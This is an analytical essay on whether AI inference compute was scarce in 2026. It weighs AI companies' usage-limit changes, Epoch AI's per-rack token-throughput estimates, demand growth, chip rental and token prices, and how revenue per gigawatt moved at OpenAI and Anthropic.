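This could mean that the new chips relieved the shortage in May and demand had largely caught up by August, or that Anthropic was using a promotion to find out how much usage it could afford to include for the price.

### Comparing the explanations

If chips are scarce, a company should set its tightest limits for the busiest hours and loosen them soon after new capacity arrives. It would probably limit subscribers first, but a serious shortage would also affect customers who pay per token.

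A company that is losing money on heavy subscribers has the flat-price problem the sceptics describe. It would probably limit flat-fee plans at all hours without limiting customers who pay per token. New chips would probably make little difference unless they were cheaper to run.

Abuse controls should affect only certain accounts, regardless of the time of day or how many chips the company has. For example, OpenAI bans sharing a login, reselling access and automatically extracting data.

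Lastly, a company may use limits to steer customers to more expensive plans. In that case, it would make its cheap plans inconvenient, let customers pay more to avoid the inconvenience, and always be eager to sell its most expensive plan.

| Event in 2026 | Scarce capacity | Loss-making subscriptions | Abuse control | Steering to dearer plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tightens limits at weekday peaks (March) | Fits | Partly | No | No |
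| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and raises subscriber and API limits (May) | Fits | No | No | No |
| OpenAI restores the five-hour limit for Plus only (August) | Partly | No | No | Fits |
| OpenAI stops selling its $200 plan (September) | Fits | Fits | No | No |
| OpenAI resumes sales and plans to halve the allowance (September) | Partly | Fits | No | Fits |
| Anthropic drops the five-hour limit for verified $200 accounts (October) | Partly | No | Partly | Fits |

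Scarce capacity fits every event at least partly, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Any limit saves some compute, so the explanation is hard to contradict. The events of March and May are the best evidence for scarce capacity because the other explanations fit them poorly.

Anthropic's peak-hour limits look more like a response to a temporary shortage than a permanent way to cut costs, because the company introduced them during a surge in demand and ended them when it rented more chips. But even these limits don't prove that Anthropic was unable to buy more chips. Electricity companies often charge more at peak times even when they could build another power station, because peak use is the reason they would need one, and an AI company could restrict peak use for the same reason.

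OpenAI's September pause in sales of its most expensive plan, at $200, counts against the idea that it was steering customers toward that plan. The pause is consistent with either a shortage of computing power or losses on heavy users. The plan cost ten times as much as Plus but offered twenty times the usage, so OpenAI earned half as much per unit from subscribers who used their full allowance as it did from Plus subscribers who did the same. Halving the $200 plan's allowance would have made those amounts equal.

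*OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept selling the API, enterprise accounts and all of its cheaper plans during the pause. OpenAI also did not restrict existing subscribers. Pausing sign-ups slows the growth of demand but doesn't reduce the current load, so OpenAI was probably close to its capacity limit rather than far beyond it.

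The October changes are the weakest evidence about capacity. OpenAI raised its limits without citing a new data centre, and Anthropic responded within a day. *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described Anthropic's move as part of a competition for users. Both companies must have believed they could serve the extra use, but competition explains the timing better than new chips do.

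Steering customers toward more expensive plans best explains who was exempted from the five-hour limit. Apart from newer Anthropic accounts, $200 subscribers at both companies no longer face it, while Plus subscribers and Anthropic's $100 customers do. Exempting the people who can cause the largest bursts of use would be odd if the only aim were to smooth the load. Abuse control plays a smaller part. Anthropic keeps the limit on newer $200 accounts until it has verified them, which makes it harder to open an account just to resell its usage.

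Mendes noted that Plus subscribers who reach a limit in Codex or Work can also buy credits and continue immediately. OpenAI therefore has some capacity for people who will pay more. Subscribers can't tell from the offer whether OpenAI's chips are busy, in which case the credits let them displace other uses such as research, or idle, in which case the limit only protects revenue.

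## Whether demand for tokens is outrunning the capacity to serve them

Usage limits show how individual companies divide up their chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to judge whether the whole industry was running short by comparing how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with rough estimates of how many tokens people wanted. It concluded that demand was probably growing much faster than supply, and that a "compute crunch" was near if it hadn't already begun. The article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter for more informal and opinionated pieces.

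### Reading and writing

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once. For each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which later tokens will need, and stores them in memory as the KV cache. In the second stage, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

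Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip. During prefill, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed determines how long the stage takes. During decode, it fetches the weights again for every step, along with the stored context of every conversation, and does fairly little arithmetic with them. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory.

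Chipmakers have started using separate hardware for each stage. On 1 December, Nvidia announced a collaboration with Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Nvidia's GB300 racks will handle prefill and Cerebras machines will handle decode, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). The companies have not yet published benchmarks for the combination.

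### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI's main example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. *B* is the number of users it serves at once.

Kimi uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. At two operations per weight, reading 8,000 tokens takes about 512 trillion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds of the rack's time. Attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Memory hardly matters at this stage, because fetching the 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.9 milliseconds however many users share them.

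To write 1,000 tokens, the rack has to fetch those weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. Fetching a user's stored context each time adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic for writing takes another 0.5 milliseconds per user.

If the rack finished reading before it began to write, its memory would be mostly idle in the first stage and its arithmetic units in the second. Providers avoid this with chunked prefill, in which the rack starts reading the next group of requests while it writes answers to the current one. The time for a full cycle is then whichever is longer, the total arithmetic or the total memory traffic:

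cycle time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

The two are equal when *B* is 869, and adding users beyond that doesn't raise total output.

| Users at once | Cycle time | Tokens a second, whole rack | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |
| 4,000 | 6.00 s | 667,000 | 167 |

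Increasing the number of users from 100 to 400 multiplies the rack's output by 3.4 and slows service to each user by only 14%. Without chunked prefill, a cycle with 869 users would take 2.17 seconds, and the rack would produce 40% less.

The figure of 869 is inexact because Epoch AI says in one passage that the arithmetic for writing takes 0.3 milliseconds but uses 0.5 in the final formula. With 0.3, batching (serving many users together) would keep helping up to about 1,090 users, and the rack could produce roughly 770,000 tokens a second.

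Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so the rack fetches the weights from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed for a given number of users and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It helps only when the rack is limited by memory rather than by arithmetic.

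With these techniques, the number of customers a rack can serve isn't fixed. As demand rises, a provider can fill its batches and then let answers get slower before it has to turn customers away. Epoch AI assumes that 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users will accept.

### Why long contexts use so much capacity

Kimi's stored context takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, so a request with 8,000 tokens needs 0.28 gigabytes and one with 128,000 tokens needs 4.5 gigabytes. The rack has to read a request's stored context again for each token it writes. Its memory can hold the model's weights plus either about 46,000 of the short requests or about 2,900 of the long ones.

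The arithmetic grows even faster, because attention relates every token to all the earlier ones. Making the input 16 times as long multiplies the attention arithmetic by 256. If attention takes 0.3 of the 1 millisecond needed to process 8,000 tokens, it takes 77 milliseconds for 128,000, while the rest of the arithmetic rises from 0.7 to 11 milliseconds. The rack then spends 88 times as long processing the input for an answer of the same length.

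Longer inputs therefore reach the limit of the rack's arithmetic capacity with far fewer users. Epoch AI calculates that with 25,000-token inputs, batching stops helping at about 130 users instead of 869. Coding agents typically send about 25,000 tokens per request, and their sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

### From one rack to the world

Real chips fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent and reproducible benchmark. The formulas fit best with chips achieving 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

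These corrections reduced the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second. Most of the reduction comes from the slower arithmetic, since 65% of 667,000 is 433,000. Batching keeps helping beyond 869 users because more users can share the fixed delay.

The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because even the largest test produced far fewer tokens than a full rack should. Epoch AI's uncorrected formulas overestimated the test results fivefold on average, though by less in the tests with the highest output.

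Nvidia had sold 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. At 400,000 tokens a second each, they could generate about 11 billion tokens a second. Nvidia had also sold 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, another Blackwell model, and these raise the total to 20 billion. The total falls to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and to 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens.

The totals count only Blackwell chips and leave out other AI chips, which had about 60% of the world's AI computing power. But Epoch AI also assumed that every Blackwell chip was installed and serving customers. OpenAI used only about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and the largest labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If the other chips were as efficient as Blackwell and half of all chips served customers, the two corrections would nearly cancel out.

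### How many tokens people want

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated 40 quadrillion a quarter for the whole industry, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures probably include input as well as output, so they can't be compared directly with the capacity estimates, which cover only output. If each request has eight input tokens for every output token, about 560 million of those 5 billion tokens would be output.

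Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers would use if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. About 47% of the world's 30 million engineers, or 14 million people, use AI every day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, averaged over the day.

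Epoch AI compared this range with all three capacity figures and concluded that Blackwell chips would struggle to meet demand at the longest context. But the range also depends on the length of the requests. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token. If agents send 128 for each one, Meta's 60 trillion tokens contain far less output, and $300 buys fewer output tokens. The table repeats the conversion for each type of request, in billions of output tokens a second.

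| Input and output per request | Blackwell capacity | Estimated industry traffic | 14 million engineers at Meta's rate | The same engineers spending $300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 7.5 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

Only the last figure in the bottom row exceeds capacity. It applies if every engineer sends very long requests and spends the full $300. That would cost their employers $4.2 billion a day, or more than $1 trillion over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year, according to a chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Apple's $300 was also the most that some engineers could spend, so it is weak evidence of what they did spend.

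Meta's figure averages over all employees, including many who don't write software, so it may understate how many tokens an engineer uses. But Meta later told staff to use fewer, which suggests that some of this use was worth less to the company than it cost.

Estimated actual traffic comes to between 3% and 8% of Blackwell's capacity, yet several companies were rationing use in the spring. One reason is that the labs' best models are probably larger than Kimi. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as margin and that Kimi's developer charges little more than its costs. If so, a token from GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to produce as one from Kimi.

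If all the traffic consisted of medium-length requests to a model that size, it would use about 12% of capacity. If half the chips are busy with research, it would use 24% of the rest. If peak traffic is also three times the average, it would use almost three quarters of those remaining chips at the busiest time, which is when Anthropic reduced its quotas.

That calculation is too pessimistic in some ways, because many of Google's tokens come from smaller models that write search summaries, and much of the industry's traffic runs on other chips. But it shows that a few plausible assumptions can change the estimate from a large surplus to a tight market. Even if there is a surplus worldwide, a particular lab may not have enough capacity, as when Anthropic was turning down its subscribers' requests while SpaceX had underused chips in Memphis.

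### When demand would overtake supply

Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and inference capacity 3.4-fold. Demand would then gain on supply by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, every year. The time until it catches up is

*t* = ln(capacity / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that capacity for agentic work had grown faster in the year to mid-2026 than raw 8-bit computing power, which had grown only 2.6-fold. Li's measure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also takes account of memory and the links between chips, which had improved more than arithmetic in the newest chips.

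The table uses Epoch AI's original estimates of demand. With capacity growing 4.6-fold, demand takes about 40% longer to catch up.

| Capacity and demand at the start (output tokens a second) | Years until demand catches up, capacity growing 3.4-fold | Capacity growing 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests: 20 billion and 200 million | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Short requests: 20 billion and 4 billion | 1.5 | 2.1 |
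| Medium requests: 6 billion and 200 million | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Medium requests: 6 billion and 4 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Long requests: 500 million and 200 million | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Long requests: 500 million and 4 billion | already short | already short |

Li's growth rate covers a single year and may not last. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually slow to 2.5-fold a year as well. Inference capacity could keep growing faster than that only if each new generation of chips is also better suited to inference.

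The growth rate of demand matters more than whether capacity grows 3.4-fold or 4.6-fold a year. In the tightest case where capacity still exceeds demand, capacity is 6 billion tokens and demand is 4 billion. If demand grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it catches up in about a year with 3.4-fold capacity growth, or in nearly five years with 4.6-fold growth.

### Whether demand really grows tenfold

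Epoch AI based its tenfold figure on the tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole. Other counts have grown faster. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, a 46-fold rise in a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

Agents account for most of the growth in OpenRouter's tokens. Their share rose from 19% to 79%, which implies that their use grew about 190-fold while other use grew 12-fold. But OpenRouter can also grow by winning customers who used to buy directly from the labs. It handles 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 410 million a second, which is less than a tenth of the estimated industry total from earlier in the year.

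Use inside the labs is growing faster still. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A year at that rate would multiply use by about 4,000, so the rate can't last long. The researchers don't pay for what they use, so their use is better evidence of how useful agents have become than of what customers would buy.

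It is hard to predict a shortage from any of these counts because they record tokens that companies actually served. If the industry served ten times as many tokens in a year when hardware capacity grew three- to fivefold, token growth wasn't limited to the rate of hardware growth. Companies must have used smaller models, made their software more efficient or put idle chips to work. Epoch AI acknowledges that more efficient models have arguably made the fast growth in tokens possible.

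A shortage depends on how much compute people want. If the compute needed for the average token falls by two-thirds each year, tenfold annual growth in tokens requires only 3.3-fold growth in compute, and demand never catches up with supply. If the average stays the same because users keep switching to larger models, compute must also grow tenfold. Token counts alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

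Token counts are even harder to interpret when agents reread the same text. An agent calls a model many times during a task, and each call usually includes everything that came before. OpenRouter says agents can read their own work dozens or hundreds of times. Each reading adds to the token count, but the chips don't have to process the old text again if the provider has stored the context.

In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced a benchmark based on real coding sessions, in which more than 95% of the input was already stored. They say that tests with fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, measure this kind of work inaccurately. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, makes the same criticism in *TEAS Bench* (2026).

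This probably makes Epoch AI's capacity figures for long requests too low, because Epoch AI treated each request as new. If 95% of a 128,000-token input is already stored, the rack has to read only 6,400 new tokens. Those tokens still have to attend to everything before them, but the time spent on arithmetic to read the input falls from 88 milliseconds to about 8. The provider needs memory to hold the stored context while the agent runs a program or waits for a search result.

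### More work from each chip

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, according to research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart summarises. That is a factor of nearly 13 a year. If people only wanted to repeat this year's tasks, the same chips could soon handle many times as many of them.

But companies also use efficiency gains to offer things that were too expensive before. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Replacing one chat with one agent task would therefore cancel out more than a year of falling costs.

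Koparkar claims that Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on agentic work, at up to 35 times lower cost. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and "up to" means that most workloads will gain less. Even so, replacing a tenth of the GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks that use the same power would raise total output to 3.9 times its previous level if the gain were 30-fold, or to 1.4 times if it were fivefold.

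Epoch AI researchers have since raised the possibility of a surplus. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers ship from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models, or about 1.9 billion using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper bases the number of chips on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production.

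Li and Bye then ask how much revenue this would require. Their main estimate implies $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, even if only 20% of the compute serves paying customers at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue continues to grow fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They leave open whether demand will grow fast enough or the new chips will produce "a glut of AI agents".

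A shortage in 2026 could be followed by a glut in 2027, because new chips take time to arrive and companies order them while demand looks strongest. Cheaper tokens could also increase demand enough to use part of the surplus. Duane McMullen, commenting on the article, objected to the assumption of current prices because, he said, prices have been halving every quarter. That is roughly true for a given level of performance, but a lab can keep its revenue up by selling a better model at the old price.

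### What prices should show

If buyers want more computing power than is available, they will bid up the rent of chips. The rent of an old chip normally falls, because newer chips do the same work for less. Performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so the rent of an H100 should fall by about 23% a year in a balanced market.

The Economist reported that rents instead rose by about 30% in the months after November 2025. If the rise took half a year, rents ended up almost 50% higher than they would have been with normal ageing. Better software could explain part of this, because it lets an old chip earn more. But software improves every year and rents had usually fallen anyway, so a sudden rise points to a tighter market.

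This evidence covers the months when labs were also tightening their limits, but the evidence for the autumn is weaker. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute for its lower margin in the third quarter, but capacity rented at short notice normally costs more even when there is plenty of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists an overview of AI chips, updated on 18 November, that still describes demand as outstripping supply. If the shortage had ended, we would expect H100 rents to start falling again, and quickly, as newer racks came into service.

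Token prices are harder to interpret. A company that rations tokens leaves its price unchanged, so prices can stay stable during a severe shortage. Falling prices are evidence against one, unless tokens have also become cheaper to produce.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and measured how they changed over 2025 and 2026. The result depends on what the buyer is paying for:

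| What the price buys | Change |
|---|---|
| A token from the same model | down about 10% a year |
| A token from a model of the same quality | down about 52% a year |
| A completed task | stopped falling |

The price per task stopped falling because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price per token fell. These models use more computing power per task, which fits Epoch AI's view that demand is rising quickly. But people may also be getting better results for the same money.

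The 52% figure depends on how Zhu measured quality. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training text, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline changed by two thirds. Roodman and Emberson estimate that cost falls 13-fold per year, far faster than either of Zhu's estimates. They measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which can drop sharply when one cheap new model appears, even if most of the prices Zhu tracked barely move.

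Lower prices also don't always mean lower costs. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* compares the cheapest models overall with the cheapest open-licence models at the same level of quality, and finds that prices fell much less among the open ones. Many companies can run the same open model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of serving it. The larger price falls overall may partly come from developers accepting lower margins, which wouldn't add capacity.

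For the same reason, a shortage would show more clearly in the prices of open models. A host that already charges little more than its costs can't absorb higher chip rents for long. If rents stayed high and software stopped improving, the price of a model like Kimi K2.6 would have to rise.

Epoch AI predicted in May that a crunch would raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Zhu's figures show no general rise by the end of August. But an average over thousands of models could easily hide a rise among the few at the frontier. Frontier labs have also mostly responded to excess demand by changing their usage limits.

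## Whether added compute turns into added revenue

If a lack of chips is holding back a company's sales, adding chips should increase its revenue. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures that seem to show this. She wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute".

| OpenAI | Capacity | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per GW |
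|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10 billion |

The ratio may have varied more than it appears to. If the true capacity in 2023 was between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, revenue per GW was between $8 billion and $13 billion.

Friar measured capacity by electric power, but OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the same two years when measured in H100-equivalents. Run-rate revenue per H100-equivalent therefore fell from $20,000 to about $12,000.

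Using revenue actually earned to calculate revenue per GW makes less difference. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its capacity averaged roughly 1.25 GW between the start and end of that year, which again gives about $10 billion per GW.

### Why compute and revenue can rise together

Two quantities that triple every year keep a constant ratio whether or not they are connected. Three annual figures can't show whether compute caused the revenue, and there are good reasons to think that revenue partly drove compute.

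Friar describes a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models attract customers, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute". In 2025 OpenAI's revenue covered well under half of its $34 billion of costs, so investors paid for much of its growth, presumably because they expected sales to keep rising. A company's compute can therefore grow with its expected revenue even if it never runs short of compute.

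If a restaurant chain always adds tables to match the number of diners it expects, and its forecasts are good, its revenue per table will be about the same every year. But an extra table would bring in nothing on a night when every diner already has a seat.

Better models can also raise both compute and revenue. A successful model attracts customers and makes investors more willing to pay for chips. Compute still contributes to revenue in this case, because the lab needed chips to train the model, but only through research and after a delay. Compute and revenue could therefore rise together even if OpenAI had no customers waiting whom it could not serve.

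Friar's capacity figures include chips used for research. If customers used about 26% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and half in 2025, as Epoch AI's breakdown suggests, the capacity serving them grew about sixfold, from 0.16 GW to 0.95 GW, while revenue grew a little over threefold. Part of the new capacity may have gone to free users. Still, if serving capacity had been the main limit on sales, we would expect revenue to have grown faster.

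A better test would use capacity that arrives early or late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a data centre that opens three months behind schedule. If sales stall until it opens and then jump, the company was probably short of compute. Annual figures are too coarse to show this.

OpenAI has since told investors that its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, while the market had been guessing almost $70 billion, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支*. If OpenAI's capacity was growing steadily towards the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters expect by December, it had about 4 to 4.5 GW at the end of September. Its revenue would then be $11 billion to $13 billion per GW, near Friar's ratio, although the capacity figure is a guess.

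### Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its capacity

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. On 28 May 2026 the company said it had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At OpenAI's ratio of $10 billion in revenue per GW, Anthropic would have needed to expand its computing capacity from 0.9 GW to 4.7 GW in under five months.

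Anthropic's computing capacity almost certainly did not grow as fast as its revenue. 22V Research (2026) used Anthropic's deals with suppliers to estimate that the company had about 2 GW at the start of 2026. Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the company added little compute in the first quarter, and Colossus 1 added about 0.3 GW in May. If nothing else arrived, revenue per GW rose from $4.5 billion at the start of the year to about $20 billion in May. If capacity was instead growing steadily towards 5 or 6 GW by December, the May figure was about $16 billion, still more than three times the figure at the start of the year.

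The 2 GW estimate may be too high for the chips that were running, since Epoch AI's estimate of a million or more H100-equivalents suggests a figure closer to 1.1 GW. A lower starting figure raises revenue per GW at both dates but hardly changes its growth rate.

By the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $81 billion. If its capacity had kept growing at the same steady rate, it would have had 4.3 to 5 GW by then, which works out to $16 billion to $19 billion of revenue per GW. So after May, its revenue and capacity may have grown at roughly the same pace, as OpenAI's did, though the assumption of steady growth could hide large swings.

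### What changes revenue per gigawatt

For a company that charges by the token, revenue per GW is the product of three things:

revenue per GW = share of capacity serving paying customers × tokens produced per GW of that capacity × average price per token

If each of these three factors rises by two thirds, revenue per GW rises 4.6-fold. Anthropic's revenue per GW had risen about that much by May, assuming Colossus 1 was the only capacity it added. The more likely causes of Anthropic's increase are more efficient models, busier chips and a more profitable mix of products. Moving chips from research to customers was probably not the cause, since research still took most of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

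Revenue per GW depends partly on which models customers use, because prices differ. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, lists output prices per million tokens of $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A customer who switches from Sonnet to Fable pays five times as much for the same number of output tokens. The switch raises revenue per GW only if Fable uses less than five times as much compute per token.

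Revenue per GW also depends on the mix of customers. Customers who pay by consumption provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers provided the rest. A subscriber who uses a full allowance usually pays less per token than a developer, and a free user pays nothing. OpenAI serves far more free users than Anthropic, which lowers its revenue per GW even if its chips are equally efficient.

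A change in what people use the models for can also have a large effect on revenue. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that users of Claude's enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code averaged under $75 a month, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent roughly 20 times as much. These heavy users need more compute, but previously idle chips may supply some of it.

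Accounting also makes Anthropic's ratio look better than OpenAI's. According to Goldman Sachs, as cited in 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts nearly the whole payment as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only what it keeps. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports nearly $100 and OpenAI would report $80. The cloud company may also run Claude on its own chips, in which case the sale would add to Anthropic's revenue but the chips would not add to its capacity.

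### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's accounts avoid some of these problems because they measure compute by what the company spent on it. On 2 November the company amended its prospectus to include third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion it had previewed to investors. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited.

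Spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77.4% from the second quarter to the third, to $9.863 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Given the nine-month total of $18.808 billion, that implies spending of about $3.39 billion in the first quarter and $5.56 billion in the second.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
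|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 72% | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 48% | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% | $1.72 |

Until the summer, compute costs had been falling rapidly as a share of revenue. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew almost 15-fold while its compute costs grew fourfold.

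Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose in the second quarter and fell in the third. Between the first and second quarters, revenue grew by $3.14 for each added dollar of compute, which brought the average for the second quarter to $2.08. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second and took in $5.4 billion more revenue, or $1.26 for each added dollar of compute.

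These figures show that revenue doesn't have to follow compute from one quarter to the next. Compute spending rose 64% in the second quarter while revenue rose 144%, then spending rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. If we read these changes the way Friar reads her three annual figures, they suggest that compute slows sales, but two changes are no better evidence than three annual figures.

The $1.26 is also not the return on the extra compute, because some of the added revenue might have come without any new chips, and some of the new chips might not earn anything until later. But the change affected profit immediately. After paying for the additional compute, Anthropic had $1.1 billion of its added revenue left for its other costs, compared with $4.6 billion a quarter earlier.

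### The cost of renting late

The $1.26 is low partly because of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic blamed for its lower margin. Anthropic said in the filing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than expected.

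The $5.0 billion is the total cost of this capacity, and Anthropic did not say how much of it was a premium. The table shows what the added revenue per added dollar of compute would have been at multi-year prices.

| Assumed premium on short-term compute | Cost at multi-year prices | Added revenue per added dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 billion | $1.26 |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | $1.64 |
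| 50% | $3.3 billion | $2.05 |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | $3.00 |

A premium of about 50% would bring the figure back to the second quarter's average. But this calculation overstates the premium's effect because it corrects only the third quarter, and Anthropic probably rented some short-term compute in the second quarter too. Total compute spending rose by only $4.3 billion, so unless Anthropic cut its long-term spending, at least $0.7 billion of the second quarter's spending was for short-term capacity. Colossus 1, which Anthropic began renting in May, could account for that.

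SpaceX may have supplied nearly all of the short-term compute. One unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.028 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the payment closely matches the cost of the short-term compute, but that neither company connects the two in its filing.

Once SpaceX delivers everything, the two SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. If the third-quarter bill was $5.0 billion, full delivery would add $4.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic would then need about $7.4 billion more revenue a quarter to keep earning $1.72 per dollar spent on compute. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027.

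Anthropic paid a premium to rent chips at short notice, which is good evidence that it wanted more compute than it had. But it was able to get them, so in the third quarter it faced a high cost more than an outright shortage. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes this as a scheduling problem, in which customers are ready before the cheaper capacity is. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute as its long-term capacity opens. This is one purpose of its commitments, which had reached about $900 billion by November.

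### Training costs in the same bill

Anthropic's compute expense covers serving customers, training and experiments, so a change in how it divides its chips among them can look like a change in what customers pay.

If 30% of the second quarter's compute bill, or $1.67 billion, went to serving customers, Anthropic earned $6.93 of revenue per dollar of serving compute. At that ratio, the third quarter's revenue would have required $2.45 billion of serving compute, or 25% of that quarter's bill. The drop from 30% to 25% would therefore explain the whole decline in revenue per dollar of total compute, even if Anthropic paid no premium for short-term capacity and demand did not weaken. About $3.5 billion of the $4.3 billion increase in the compute bill would have gone to research.

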